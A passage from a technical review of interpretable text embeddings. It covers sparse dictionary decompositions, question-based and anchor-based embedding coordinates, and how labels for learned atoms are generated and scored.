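| Word 3 | (1, 1) | 20.8% | 18.8% | 39.6% |
| Sentence | (1, 0.67) | 62.4% | 37.6% | 100% |

A dictionary for whole sentences can produce only the bottom row.

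The shares depend on a convention for dividing the overlap between atoms. The first atom's 1.4 consists of 1 from its own weight squared and 0.4 from its overlap with the second atom. The second atom's 0.84 consists of 0.44 from its own weight squared and the same 0.4. The overlap accounts for over a third of the squared length, and the formula splits it evenly between the two atoms. If the atoms were perpendicular, there would be no overlap to split.

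Overlap also explains negative contributions. If the second atom were (−0.6, 0.8) and the average code (2, 0.5), the embedding would be (1.7, 0.4). The second atom's inner product with the embedding is −0.7, so its contribution is −0.35. The shares are then 111% and −11%. The second atom is active, but along the first coordinate it cancels part of what the first atom adds. A negative share therefore doesn't mean that the sentence lacks the property. It can arise only when atoms overlap, because for perpendicular atoms aₖ is the square of z̄ₖ, which can't be negative. Tehenan and colleagues found some negative contributions in their 64-atom dictionary and attribute them to overlap. Most of the dictionary's atoms are nearly perpendicular, but there are a few tight clusters, where negative contributions are most likely to occur.

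The shares are less reliable when reconstruction is poor. Suppose the embedding in the three-word example had a third coordinate of 1, which neither atom can represent. The atoms would then account for 69% of its squared length of 3.24. Tehenan and colleagues scale the contributions to sum to one, so the shares would still be 62% and 38%. Dividing by ‖s‖² instead would show that 31% is unaccounted for. The difference matters for a dictionary that spans at most a sixth of the dimensions.

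On average across the data set, a few atoms dominated the sentence embeddings, while an atom for numerals contributed little. But a high average doesn't show that an atom helps to tell sentences apart, because an atom that adds the same large amount to every sentence would also rank near the top.

Tehenan and colleagues also added up contributions by grammatical class, dividing each atom's contribution among the classes according to how often words of each class activate it. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed the most, and punctuation contributed far less. Among dependency relations, subjects, objects and the root contributed the most. The root is the word at the top of the sentence's grammatical tree, usually the main verb. They take its high share as support for theories that place the core of a sentence's meaning in the root.

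That reading may be right, but dividing credit according to frequency is crude. If nouns activate an atom strongly and commas activate it weakly but just as often, both get the same credit. The word-by-word split in the table avoids this. Common classes also get more credit because they have more words, but this can't fully explain the result, since punctuation is common too.

### What averaging does to a sparse code

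The average of sparse codes need not be sparse. Each token has at most five active atoms, but different tokens use different ones, and an atom is active in the average if any token used it (unless positive and negative weights happen to cancel). Thirteen tokens are enough to activate all 64 atoms. If each token picked its five atoms at random, the expected number of active atoms after n tokens would be

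64 × (1 − (59/64)ⁿ)

This gives 28 atoms for seven tokens, the average sentence length in Tehenan and colleagues' sample, and 51 atoms for twenty. Real words share more atoms than random ones do, so the true numbers are probably lower. Even so, the code for an ordinary sentence can include most of the atoms in the dictionary. When it does, the earlier argument for trusting atoms, that a short description is more likely to be meaningful, still applies to the tokens but not to the sentence.

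Using a larger dictionary reduces the fraction of atoms that are active in a text, but it doesn't reduce the number of active atoms a reader has to examine. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses 32,768 atoms with 16 active per token and sums the codes over a text, so 100 tokens can activate up to 1,600 atoms. Readers need some way to shorten this list, such as keeping only the atoms with the largest contributions, but the remaining atoms no longer add up to the embedding.

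Averaging also discards how an atom's weight was spread over the sentence. In a four-word sentence, an atom with weight 1 on every word and an atom with weight 4 on a single word both average 1. The first might represent a formal tone, and the second a name that occurs once. The embedding doesn't distinguish these patterns, so a decomposition of it shouldn't either, but a person would explain the atom's presence differently in each case. The token codes still show how the weight was spread, and Tehenan and colleagues report each atom's variance alongside its mean. In their dictionary, most means were similar while the variances differed widely, which suggests that some atoms are broadly active and others respond to particular words or contexts.

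Attention moves information between tokens before the dictionary is applied, which also limits how well an atom can be traced to a word, even without averaging. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) cites a finding by Gurnee and Tegmark that a language model's vector for a full stop contains summary information about the sentence before it. An atom on the full stop may therefore represent something that the earlier words expressed. Tehenan and colleagues saw signs that later tokens activate more informative atoms than early ones, and they suspect this is because later tokens have absorbed more context. However, their models give every token access to the whole sentence, so position alone doesn't explain the difference.

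Tehenan and colleagues analysed only mean pooling, but the derivation also holds for a weighted average if the codes are averaged with the same weights. It fails for max pooling, because taking the maximum in each coordinate does not preserve sums. If the model instead uses a single token's vector, often that of a special start or end token, the code of that vector is already the sentence's code, and it stays sparse. But it does not show which words the information came from, because attention gathered that information in earlier layers, and an explanation would have to trace it through them. A special token also has no part of speech, so the supervised objective has no label for it.

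### Encoding the average and averaging the encodings

To get a sentence code from a dictionary trained on tokens, one can either encode each token and average the codes, as above, or average the token vectors first and encode the result. If the encoder is fully linear, with z = Wx + c, both give the same code, because the average of Wxₜ + c is Ws + c. Tehenan and colleagues' preferred dictionary has a linear encoder, but limiting the code to five active atoms is a non-linear step if the choice of atoms depends on the vector.

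With a Top-k encoder, the average of the token codes and the code of the average vector can have no active atoms in common. For example, with three perpendicular atoms and k = 1, a text might have two token vectors, (3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 3). The token codes are (3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3), which average to (1.5, 0, 1.5). The average vector is (1.5, 2, 1.5), and its code is (0, 2, 0). The second atom is present in both token vectors but is the strongest in neither, so it appears only when the vectors are averaged before encoding.

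Der and colleagues measured how well encoders trained on token vectors reconstruct averaged vectors. They averaged the internal vectors of a chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, over each turn (one complete message by the user or the assistant). They trained one dictionary on these averages, one on single tokens, and a "nested" one on both. Each had 32,768 atoms, of which 128 were active on average. The error in the table is the squared error divided by the squared length of the vectors, so a model that always outputs zero would score 1.

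| Dictionary trained on | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn averages | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Single tokens | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Both (nested) | 0.116 | 0.167 |

The token dictionary does more than three times worse on averages than the dictionary trained on them. The dictionary trained on averages does worse on token vectors than outputting nothing. Averages evidently differ from typical token vectors, so an encoder trained on one kind shouldn't be used on the other without a check. The figure of 0.355 is not evidence against averaging token codes, which has the error guarantee described above.

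Hara and colleagues found that token vectors within a text tend to lie closer together in embedding models. The gap may therefore be smaller for these models, and this would be easy to test.

### Tokens, chunks and sentences as units

If the encoder has to match its input, the researcher must choose which unit of text to train on. Der and colleagues argue for longer units, because many token atoms detect specific words or grammatical patterns. A topic or tone affects many tokens in a passage, while the details of each word change from one token to the next. Averaging the token vectors keeps what persists and smooths out the rest. It also shortens the code. Their turns average about 168 tokens, so a token dictionary produces about 21,500 activations per turn, compared with about 128 for the turn dictionary.

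One of their examples is a reply that wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The turn dictionary activates an atom for incorrect answers to this type of puzzle, while the token dictionary activates only atoms for digits and numerical reasoning. They picked the example by hand for its contrast. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) summarise a broader comparison with a language model as judge. The judge preferred the turn atoms as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to use the list of atoms to pick out the right turn among ten, it succeeded 95% of the time with token atoms and 74% with turn atoms. The token atoms often preserved the specific words and phrases that identify a text.

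Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, separated two things that change when the unit grows: what the encoder receives and what it has to predict. They cut documents into neighbouring chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, ran each chunk through Qwen3.5-9B-Base (a text generator) on its own, and averaged its internal vectors. Their three chunk-level autoencoders differ only in their targets. For neighbouring chunks A and B with averages μ_A and μ_B:

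- Mean-Chunk encodes μ_A and rebuilds μ_A.
- Cross-Chunk encodes μ_A and predicts μ_B, and the reverse.
- Joint-Chunk encodes μ_A once, rebuilds μ_A from the full code, and predicts μ_B from the first half of the atoms.

Predicting the neighbouring passage should favour what two passages of a document share, such as their subject, over the wording of either. Wang and colleagues compared the dictionaries trained this way with a standard token dictionary and a "temporal" one, whose training also pulls the codes of adjacent tokens together. All the dictionaries had 65,536 atoms, with an average of 128 active, and were trained on the same billion tokens of text.

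They drew 1,000 atoms at random from each dictionary and showed a language model ten passages that strongly activated each one. An atom passed as high-level if at least six passages shared a concept and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain the pattern. In Mean-Chunk 34.8% of atoms passed, compared with 17.2% in the standard token dictionary. Encoding averages therefore doubled the share without changing the type of target.

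The target mattered more for finding related text. Wang and colleagues used each dictionary to rank 749 candidates for a query chunk. Only one candidate came from the same document as the query, and the two shared few words. Cross-Chunk ranked that candidate in the top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the temporal token dictionary. Another test measured how often a scientific paper's nearest neighbours belonged to the same discipline. Cross-Chunk reached 70.6%, but Mean-Chunk (66.6%) did no better than the standard token dictionary (66.7%). The temporal token dictionary narrowly came first on a measure of how cleanly whole disciplines separate.

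The largest reported gap, which is also the hardest to interpret, comes from a test of backtracking, where a text revises an earlier plan. Wang and colleagues looked for atoms that detect backtracking, then rewrote the passages without cue words such as "wait". Mean-Chunk's atom still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the token dictionaries' atoms detected under 5%. However, the rewriting removed the words that had activated the token dictionaries' atoms, so the test targeted their weakness. On the original passages, the temporal token dictionary had the highest detection rate, averaged over five kinds of reasoning. The results also depend on how token codes are combined. Wang and colleagues originally scored a document by its strongest single token. When they averaged the standard dictionary's codes within chunks and reset the detection threshold, its backtracking atom rejected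 misleading cue words 24 percentage points more often but missed genuine cases 31 points more often.

Cross-Chunk succeeds at giving a sparse description of a text, but it doesn't decompose the text's embedding. Its weighted atoms add up to an estimate of the neighbouring passage rather than the input vector, so the contribution formula doesn't apply to it. Mean-Chunk and the half of Joint-Chunk that reconstructs its own input don't have this problem.

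None of these experiments used an embedding model, and most of the texts were much longer than a sentence. The smoothing argument is weaker for short texts. If the word-specific parts of n token vectors are unrelated and similar in size, averaging reduces their squared size to 1/n, which is less than 1% for a turn of 168 tokens but 14% for a sentence of seven. Shin and Kim's whole-sentence dictionary has an atom for the name "Ajax", so information about individual words can remain after averaging.

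A token dictionary can trace each atom to words, and a dictionary trained on averages gives a shorter code. Der and colleagues' nested design comes close to offering both. It reserves half of the atoms for an inner set and adds a second term to the usual token loss:

Σₜ ‖xₜ − x̂ₜ‖² + α‖x̄ − x̂_inner‖²

Here x̄ is the average vector, and x̂_inner is its reconstruction from the inner atoms alone. The full dictionary is trained to rebuild tokens, and the inner atoms are trained to rebuild averages. This dictionary was almost as accurate on each task as one trained only for that task (see the table of errors). Der and colleagues also tried two separate dictionaries with 64 active atoms each, one for the average and one for the tokens' differences from it. That version was less accurate on both tasks, with errors of 0.128 and 0.212.

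## Embeddings whose dimensions are named in advance

With a learned dictionary, researchers have to work out what each atom means after training. In another family of methods, they first choose a list of meanings, such as the answers to a set of yes/no questions, and then build a vector whose coordinates should measure them. A coordinate may not measure what it is named for, and the new vector may also differ from the embedding the researchers set out to understand.

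### Blocks trained on meaning graphs

*SBERT studies Meaning Representations* (Opitz and Frank, 2022) introduced S3BERT, an early example. It starts from a small embedding model with 384 dimensions and reserves 15 blocks of 16 output coordinates, each for one aspect of meaning, such as negation or quantifiers. The other 144 coordinates form an unnamed residual.

The aspects come from Abstract Meaning Representation, a notation that represents a sentence as a graph of events, people and things, with links for who did what to whom. Existing metrics compare two such graphs, either as a whole or in a single aspect, and return a score from 0 to 1. Opitz and Frank parsed 1.5 million sentence pairs into graphs and computed these scores. The parsing took about three weeks on one graphics card, and the scoring took three more days. Once trained, the model runs without the parser or the metrics.

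Training combines two losses. Let Fₖ and F′ₖ be the k-th blocks of two sentences, and Mₖ the score of their graphs on aspect k. The decomposition loss for the pair is

(1/15) Σₖ ( Mₖ − βₖ cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ) )²

where βₖ is a learned scaling factor. This loss sets how similar two sentences should be within a block, but not what any of the 16 numbers means. A reader can therefore compare two sentences on negation but can't read the negation block of a single sentence.

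The consistency loss compares the whole embeddings e and e′ with the embeddings e₀ and e₀′ from a frozen copy of the original model:

( cos(e₀, e₀′) − cos(e, e′) )²

This loss keeps the overall similarity scores close to the original model's, and the residual can hold whatever the graphs don't capture. With the loss, the correlation with human similarity ratings on a standard benchmark was 83.7 (×100), slightly above the original model's 83.1. Without it, the correlation fell to 51.7.

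The blocks fit their aspects unevenly. For 2,500 held-out pairs, Opitz and Frank correlated the graph scores with the similarity of the matching blocks, and with the similarity of the complete original embeddings:

| Aspect | Original embedding | S3BERT block |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 76.7 | 74.0 |
| Semantic roles | 48.3 | 60.8 |
| Quantifiers | 11.5 | 74.6 |
| Named entities | −14.4 | 51.1 |
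| Negation | −2.0 | 33.0 |

The largest gains are in aspects that the original similarity score mostly did not reflect. The metric gives a pair perfect agreement when neither sentence contains a negation, so many pairs probably have the same target score. This may partly explain the low figure for negation.

A well-trained block can still have little influence on the overall similarity, which is a weighted sum over the blocks and the residual R:

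cos(e, e′) = Σₖ wₖ cos(Fₖ, F′ₖ) + w_R cos(R, R′), where wₖ = ‖Fₖ‖‖F′ₖ‖ / (‖e‖‖e′‖)

and w_R has the same form. On the benchmark, the similarity of the residuals alone had a correlation of 99.3 with the overall score, so the unnamed part ranks sentence pairs almost exactly as the whole vector does. In one of Opitz and Frank's examples, the sentences are "two cats are looking at a window" and "a white cat looking out of a window". People rated their similarity at 0.52, while S3BERT and the original model both gave about 0.7. The quantifier blocks had a similarity of −0.15, which Opitz and Frank offer as a possible reason for the lower human rating. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the model's own score, which stayed high despite the mismatch.

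### Coordinates that answer questions

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced QA-Emb, which makes each coordinate readable by tying it to a yes/no question. A language model writes questions suited to a task, such as "Does the input mention time?". A language model then answers every question for every text, and each answer becomes a coordinate, 1 for yes and 0 for no.

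Benara and colleagues used these vectors to predict brain scans of three people who had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. With 674 questions, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the measured responses. This was 26% better than an established readable baseline of 985 word statistics and 5% better than BERT, but 7% worse than the best of several larger language models. For one participant, 29 selected questions were enough to beat the baseline. A neuroscientist can read all 29 and see which brain regions each one helps predict. The question about physical settings, for example, had high weights in regions known to respond to places.

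The drawback is that each text requires a separate language-model call for every question. Benara and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model to answer all 674 questions in a single pass. Its answers matched the larger model's 88.5% of the time and predicted brain responses almost as well.

A general-purpose embedding needs questions that separate texts of every kind. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, found that questions written from a few examples tend to be generic, with "yes" as the answer for a large share of texts. Their method, CQG-MBQA, generates more specific ones by contrast:

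1. Embed a large collection of texts with an ordinary dense model and group the vectors into clusters.
2. For each cluster, show a language model some texts from it, some from neighbouring clusters and some from elsewhere. Ask for questions whose answer is yes for the first group and no for the rest.
3. Try out each question on sampled texts. Its quality is the share of yes answers inside the cluster minus the share outside. Keep the best questions and drop near-duplicates.

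Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with animals. The question "Does it live in water?" is too broad to separate whales and dolphins from sharks, giraffes and eagles, because sharks also live in water. A question about echolocation separates the two groups, and it also applies to bats, which were not in the example.

A trained model then answers the questions in place of the language model. It runs the text through a frozen dense encoder once and passes the resulting vector to a small classifier for each question. The classifiers learn from a language model's answers on about 1,000 texts per question and reproduce its answers with 96% accuracy. Sun and colleagues estimate that answering 10,000 questions about 8.8 million web passages would cost $244,551 with GPT-4o-mini, a cheap commercial model at the time, and about $41 with their classifiers.

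The vectors still take a long time to read. When Sun and colleagues compared pairs of sentences, the two sentences in a pair shared a yes on 449 questions on average. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) shorten this list by arranging the questions in a hierarchy. They divide 6.8 million texts into 40 clusters, then split each cluster into five, three times over. Generating questions at each level gives 213 broad questions at the top and 861, 3,462 and 13,914 increasingly specific ones below. To link each specific question to a parent on the level above, they turn the questions into statements and use a language-inference model to pick the parent statement that the specific one most probably implies. A reader then sees a few parent questions instead of many specific ones, while the software still compares texts on the specific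 ones.

In *QIME*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) adapt the contrastive method to medicine. They use a standard medical vocabulary to identify the medical concepts in each cluster, then give those concepts to the language model that writes the questions. The resulting vector has 8,855 coordinates. Generating questions without these concepts lowered average scores on every type of task they tested.

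### Similarity to known texts and words

Coordinates can also be named after existing texts. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) selects up to 500 "anchor texts" from a collection of 6.8 million by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly adds a text far from all those already chosen, so that the anchors cover a wide range of meanings. Each coordinate of a new text is the cosine similarity between its dense embedding and that of one anchor. The method requires no language model, only one pass through the dense encoder and up to 500 cosine computations per text.

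If x is the text's embedding and aᵢ that of anchor i, both scaled to length 1, the coordinate is

cᵢ = aᵢ · x

A text's similarity to an anchor differs from the weight of an atom in a sparse code. If two anchors both concern chest pain, a text about chest pain scores high on both, whereas a sparse code could use just one of them. Adding up the anchors, weighted by these scores, also doesn't give the text's embedding. The scores have no natural zero to mark an unrelated anchor. In an example from Wang, Shen and Huang, a paper title about recognising names in text has a similarity of 0.76 to an anchor on the same subject, but 0.36 and 0.38 to two anchors about antennas.

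Word vectors can be written as sums of features that are named in advance. Templeton (2020), in *Inherently Interpretable Sparse Word Embeddings through Sparse Coding*, applies ordinary sparse coding to word vectors, but chooses the dictionary in advance instead of learning it. The atoms are word vectors (about 3,000 common nouns, verbs and adjectives) and a few grammatical directions, such as the average of all noun vectors, as in the equation for "carbon" quoted earlier. Templeton first removes the grammatical directions from the word atoms, so that an atom such as "swimming" doesn't also encode a verb form.

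The fixed dictionary had only slightly higher reconstruction error than the learned dictionary of Faruqui and colleagues. In an intruder test like theirs, people found the word that didn't belong 80% of the time with the fixed dictionary, 77% with the learned one, and 31% with the original vectors. When they also saw the atom's name, they succeeded 84% of the time.

### What the names cost

Most of these methods have been tested on the same three kinds of benchmark. In the table, similarity is the correlation with human ratings of sentence pairs, search measures the quality of the top ten results, and clustering measures agreement with known categories. Each score has a maximum of 100. AnglE is the dense model that provides the embeddings for LDIR and the hierarchical questions.

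| Method | Coordinates | Similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE (dense) | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
| LDIR | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| LDIR | 200 | 82.0 | 45.6 | 38.4 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 4 | 13,914 | 79.3 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 3 | 3,462 | 78.8 | 27.3 | 36.9 |
| Hierarchical questions, level 1 | 213 | 66.9 | 6.4 | 26.3 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
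| QA-Emb questions, trained answering model | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 |

Although there are slightly fewer contrastive questions, they do much better than the QA-Emb-style ones. The hierarchy itself doesn't raise scores, but it shortens the list of questions to read. When Oda and colleagues rebuilt CQG-MBQA with their own settings, it scored 79.3, 30.9 and 38.2, about the same as the lowest level of their hierarchy.

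Search performance suffers most. BM25, an older formula that ranks documents by shared keywords, scores 43.2 on the same search tasks, well ahead of every question-based vector and not far behind LDIR. This is probably because the questions are about what the texts in a cluster share, while a search often depends on a name or fact that only one document contains.

None of these vectors takes less computation than the dense embedding, because the encoder has to run before the answers or similarities can be computed. But they can take less space. CQG-MBQA's 9,614 yes/no answers fit into about 1.2 kilobytes, while AnglE's 1,024 numbers take 4 kilobytes at the usual precision.

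With about 20 active atoms per word, Templeton's word codes worked slightly better than the original 300-dimensional vectors for classifying film reviews (86.5% against 85.4%). But on analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", accuracy fell from 88% with the original vectors to 20% with the codes. Vectors rebuilt from the codes reached only 33%, so much of the loss came from information the codes left out.

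### Replacing a vector and explaining it

High scores show that a vector with named dimensions is useful, but not that it explains an existing embedding. Suppose a company's search engine returns a surprising document, and someone wants to know what made the document's embedding similar to the query's. A learned dictionary describes the vectors the engine used, with some reconstruction error. QA-Emb can't answer the question, because its coordinates come from running another model on the text. They might indicate that both texts mention time even if the engine's embeddings don't encode this.

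S3BERT can't show what information the original embeddings contained, because it retrains the model. Its new embeddings give overall scores similar to those of the originals, but training may have added some of the information in the negation block. Opitz and Frank also tested whether the original coordinates could be sorted into blocks without retraining. The best assignment reached a correlation (×100) of only 3.4 for negation and 11.8 for quantifiers. The original embeddings could still encode this information along directions that combine many coordinates.

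CQG-MBQA is closer to the original vector than QA-Emb because its classifiers receive only the dense embedding. Each classifier is in effect a probe named by a question, so a correct answer doesn't show that the information affects the cosine. LDIR's coordinates are also direct measurements of the original embedding, but its 500 anchors leave at least 524 of the 1,024 dimensions unmeasured, and the coordinates are similarities to other texts rather than parts of the vector. Of the methods with named coordinates, only Templeton's rebuilds the original vector from named parts, and it does so for words rather than sentences.

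Yes/no coordinates can describe an existing embedding instead of replacing it. *ISBC* (Iacus and Qi, 2026) learns a small set of them from frozen embeddings, together with a decoder that reconstructs those embeddings. The coordinates have no names until someone inspects the documents that activate them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also favors learned features over axes defined beforehand, because learned features need less curation.

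Replacing the vector does have one clear advantage. If the search engine itself uses the yes/no vectors u and v, their cosine is

cos(u, v) = (number of shared yes answers) / √( (yes answers in u) × (yes answers in v) )

If two texts have 1,000 yes answers each and share 449 of them, their cosine similarity is exactly 0.449. The number of shared yes answers and the two totals fully determine the score, so there is no reconstruction error. This exact explanation may justify some loss of accuracy in a new system for a hospital or a court. It does not explain the scores of a system already in use, because that system computes them from a different embedding.

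### Whether a coordinate is true to its name

Even a complete explanation of the score can mislead if the model's answers to the questions are wrong. But a person can measure these errors by reading the texts and answering the same questions. Benara and colleagues tested language models on 54 sets of texts with known answers. Accuracy was fairly high on average but near chance for "Is the input about math research?". The texts for which the correct answer was no came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and the models answered yes for most of them.

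Answering with classifiers adds a second source of error. If CQG-MBQA's 96% accuracy held for every text, about 385 of its 9,614 answers per text would differ from the language model's, which is a lot compared with the 449 yes answers that two sentences typically share. The 96% figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often the right answer is no. If it were no 90% of the time, a classifier that always output no would be 90% accurate.

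Oda and colleagues count an answer as yes when the classifier's estimated probability of yes exceeds a threshold. Scores on all three tasks peaked at a threshold of about 0.3, but that threshold may not give the most accurate answers. It allows a coordinate to be "yes" even when the classifier assigns "no" a higher probability. Oda and colleagues warn that a low threshold may produce yes answers that a human reader would disagree with.

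Replacing specific questions with their parents adds to the problem, because nobody asks the parent question about the text. For many pairs of levels, the inference model judged that just over two thirds of the specific questions implied their parent. In one example, "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?" becomes "Does the article discuss physical or anatomical concepts?". For an article on health insurance, the answer to the first question would be yes, but the answer to the second would be no.

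The clearest conflict between scores and names comes from QIME. Tang and colleagues built one version with trained classifiers and another that doesn't answer the questions at all. The second version embeds the text and the questions with MedEmbed, a dense medical model, and sets the coordinates of 256 questions to 1, chosen for their similarity to the text and their variety. This version scored higher on all three kinds of task:

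| | Similarity | Search | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedEmbed (dense) | 87.0 | 49.4 | 44.6 |
| QIME, similarity to questions | 79.7 | 41.1 | 44.9 |
| QIME, trained classifiers | 61.9 | 32.2 | 43.6 |

The questions have in effect become anchor texts, and a 1 no longer means yes. Tang and colleagues give the example of a note about a patient with lung cancer and chest pain. A scan found no blocked coronary artery but showed that the cancer had spread. One of the three top questions is whether there is evidence of a bacterial infection of the heart. The question matches the note's general subject, but the note mentions no infection, so the correct answer is no. Higher benchmark scores are therefore not evidence that the coordinates mean what their questions suggest.

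LDIR's coordinates can't be checked against a correct answer, because a similarity to an anchor text doesn't show which aspect of the anchor matched. For the same note, one of LDIR's three strongest anchors is a horoscope for people born under the sign of Cancer, with a similarity of 0.50. The shared word is the obvious explanation, but it can't be confirmed from the coordinate. Wang, Shen and Huang acknowledge that their coordinates are less explicit than answers to questions. They tried to separate the aspects with four encoders, each trained on a different task such as grammar or sentiment. This version averaged 61.4 on three sets of sentence pairs, while the ordinary 500-anchor version averaged about 81.

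Atoms named after words can also represent something other than what their names suggest. In Templeton's dictionary, the atom "cruft" helps to represent technical terms, fantasy terms and acronyms. The atom "shall" had a surprisingly large positive weight in the classifier for film reviews. Its top words were "henceforth", "herein", "hereafter", "thereof" and "hereby", so Templeton concluded that it represents a formal, somewhat archaic tone. Although the atom was named in advance, its meaning became clear only from the words that activated it, as with a learned atom.

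## How atoms get their labels and how the labels are scored

A learned atom starts as a direction with a number but no label, and its label has to come from the texts that activate it. A person can read these texts for a few atoms, but a typical dictionary has thousands, so researchers have a language model read the texts and write the labels. The model can write a plausible label that doesn't match what the texts have in common, so researchers also need a way to test the labels.

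### Writing a label and testing it

O'Neill and colleagues use two models, which they call the Interpreter and the Predictor:

1. For each atom, collect the five abstracts that activate it most strongly and some random abstracts that don't activate it.
2. Ask the Interpreter (GPT-4o) for a label that names what the active abstracts share and the inactive ones lack.
3. Draw three random abstracts that activate the atom and three that don't.
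4. Show the Predictor (the cheaper GPT-4o-mini) the label and one of these abstracts at a time. It states its confidence that the abstract activates the atom, from −1 (certainly not) to +1 (certainly).
5. The label score is the correlation between the six confidence values and the truth, which is +1 for active and −1 for inactive.

The median score was between 0.85 and 0.98 in the astronomy dictionaries and between 0.65 and 0.71 in the machine-learning ones. Scores were higher in dictionaries with fewer atoms and fewer active atoms per text, probably because their atoms are broader and therefore easier to label.

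Six texts give only a rough measurement of an atom's score. If the Predictor is fully confident every time, one mistake lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.71. A Predictor that guessed at random would get all six right for about one atom in 64, or 144 of the 9,216 atoms in the largest of the three main dictionaries. The median over thousands of atoms is fairly robust to such luck, but a single atom's score is not.

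*Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* reports higher scores for atoms of text embeddings than for atoms of a language model's internal vectors. This may just be because it is easier to decide whether a whole abstract fits a label than whether a single word does, so the higher scores don't necessarily mean that embeddings decompose more cleanly.

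### Strong and weak activations

The texts that activate an atom most strongly often have something in common that the other texts activating it lack. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an atom that fires on Wikipedia articles about European leaders. A label based on only the strongest tenth of its activations might be "articles about Napoleon". O'Neill and colleagues' test can catch this error because it draws active abstracts at random, and some of them won't fit a label that is too narrow.

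Shin and Kim label their atoms from the strongest activations alone. They first select atoms that overlap little with the others, then show GPT-4o-mini the top sentences for each (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number) and ask for the most specific pattern they share. If the sentences have no common thread, the model must answer "Unlabelable". Shin and Kim report that most of the selected atoms received a label, but they don't say how many did or how many atoms they selected. The prompt contains no sentences that don't activate the atom, and no second model tests the labels on new sentences. A labeled atom's top sentences therefore have something in common, but the atom may not fire on other sentences of that kind, and its weaker activations may not fit the label.

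How much this matters depends on how common the atom is. The median atom in their dictionary fires on about 38 sentences, so the top 20 are about half of them. For an atom that fires on 1% of the 3.8 million sentences, the top 20 are about one in 1,900.

Movva and colleagues instead show the labelling model ten texts from the top tenth of an atom's activations and ten from the bottom tenth, and ask what distinguishes the two groups. For some smaller collections, they widen the top group to the upper fifth or half. They also tried the usual contrast between the texts with the very strongest activations and random texts, which scored about as well but tended to produce narrower labels. Because their method uses weak activations as the contrast, the label describes only what makes the atom fire strongly, and may not apply when the atom has a low weight in a sparse code.

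### What a balanced test leaves out

Half of the texts in O'Neill and colleagues' test activate the atom, but in the whole collection very few do. Suppose an atom is active in 1 text in 1,000. A judge who sees only the label correctly predicts activation for 90% of the active texts, and wrongly predicts it for 10% of the inactive ones. Among 100,000 texts, 100 activate the atom and the judge finds 90 of them. The judge also predicts activation for 9,990 of the 99,900 inactive texts. The share of its positive predictions that are right is

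90 / (90 + 9,990) = 0.9%

The same judge's results differ greatly from test to test. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of the hit rate and the precision.

| | Half of the texts active | 1 in 1,000 active |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Hit rate (active texts found) | 90% | 90% |
| Precision (positive predictions that are right) | 90% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Correlation | 0.80 | 0.08 |

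The average atom in O'Neill and colleagues' main dictionaries is active in 1 of every 144 to 192 abstracts, so precision would be around 5%. Shin and Kim's median atom is active in 1 of every 100,000 sentences, so only about 1 in 11,000 positive predictions would be right.

For the atom in the table, half of the positive predictions would be right only if the false-alarm rate fell below 0.09%. A researcher can't measure a rate that low with three inactive texts, or even with a hundred. Accuracy is no more informative here than for the yes/no classifiers, since always predicting "inactive" would score 99.9%. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) reports F1 instead for this reason. But F1 reflects an atom's rarity only if the atom is as rare in the test texts as it is overall, or if the researcher corrects for the difference. O'Neill and colleagues also computed F1, on the same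 six abstracts.

Balanced tests inflate the scores of overly broad labels the most. Suppose the atom for the Ramones had the label "punk bands", and the collection contained twice as many sentences about punk bands as about the Ramones. If the atom is active in 1 sentence in 1,000, three random inactive sentences will include one about another punk band only about 0.3% of the time. The label would almost always get a perfect score, even though the atom is inactive on half of the sentences about punk bands.

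Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 scoring measures for this weakness. For units with known concepts in vision and language models, they randomly added false positives until each concept covered twice as many inputs. A sound measure should then give a lower score. Ordinary correlation fell noticeably for 99.9% of the units, but for only 60% when half of the sample came from the strongest activations, as is common practice. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive inputs, fell for 54%. The hit rate never fell, because a broader label still covers everything the narrower one did. Only five measures passed both this test and the opposite one, which randomly removed half of each concept's inputs: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, and two related measures of overlap. The other measures failed mostly on rare concepts.

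How serious this is depends on how the label is used. Someone reading a decomposition starts from an active atom and wants to know whether its label fits the text. A 90% hit rate serves that reader well, as long as the label is specific enough to be informative. Using the label to predict whether the atom is active is much riskier. In the example above, the atom is inactive in 9,990 of the 10,080 texts that seem to fit the label, so its absence from a sparse code is almost no evidence that a text lacks the property.

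### Whether atoms fire consistently

A label can predict an atom's activations poorly because the label is wrong, or because the atom activates on only some of the texts the label describes. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measure the second problem without using a label. They show a language model 15 passages that activate an atom and ask it to write ten new ones of the same kind. The atom's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

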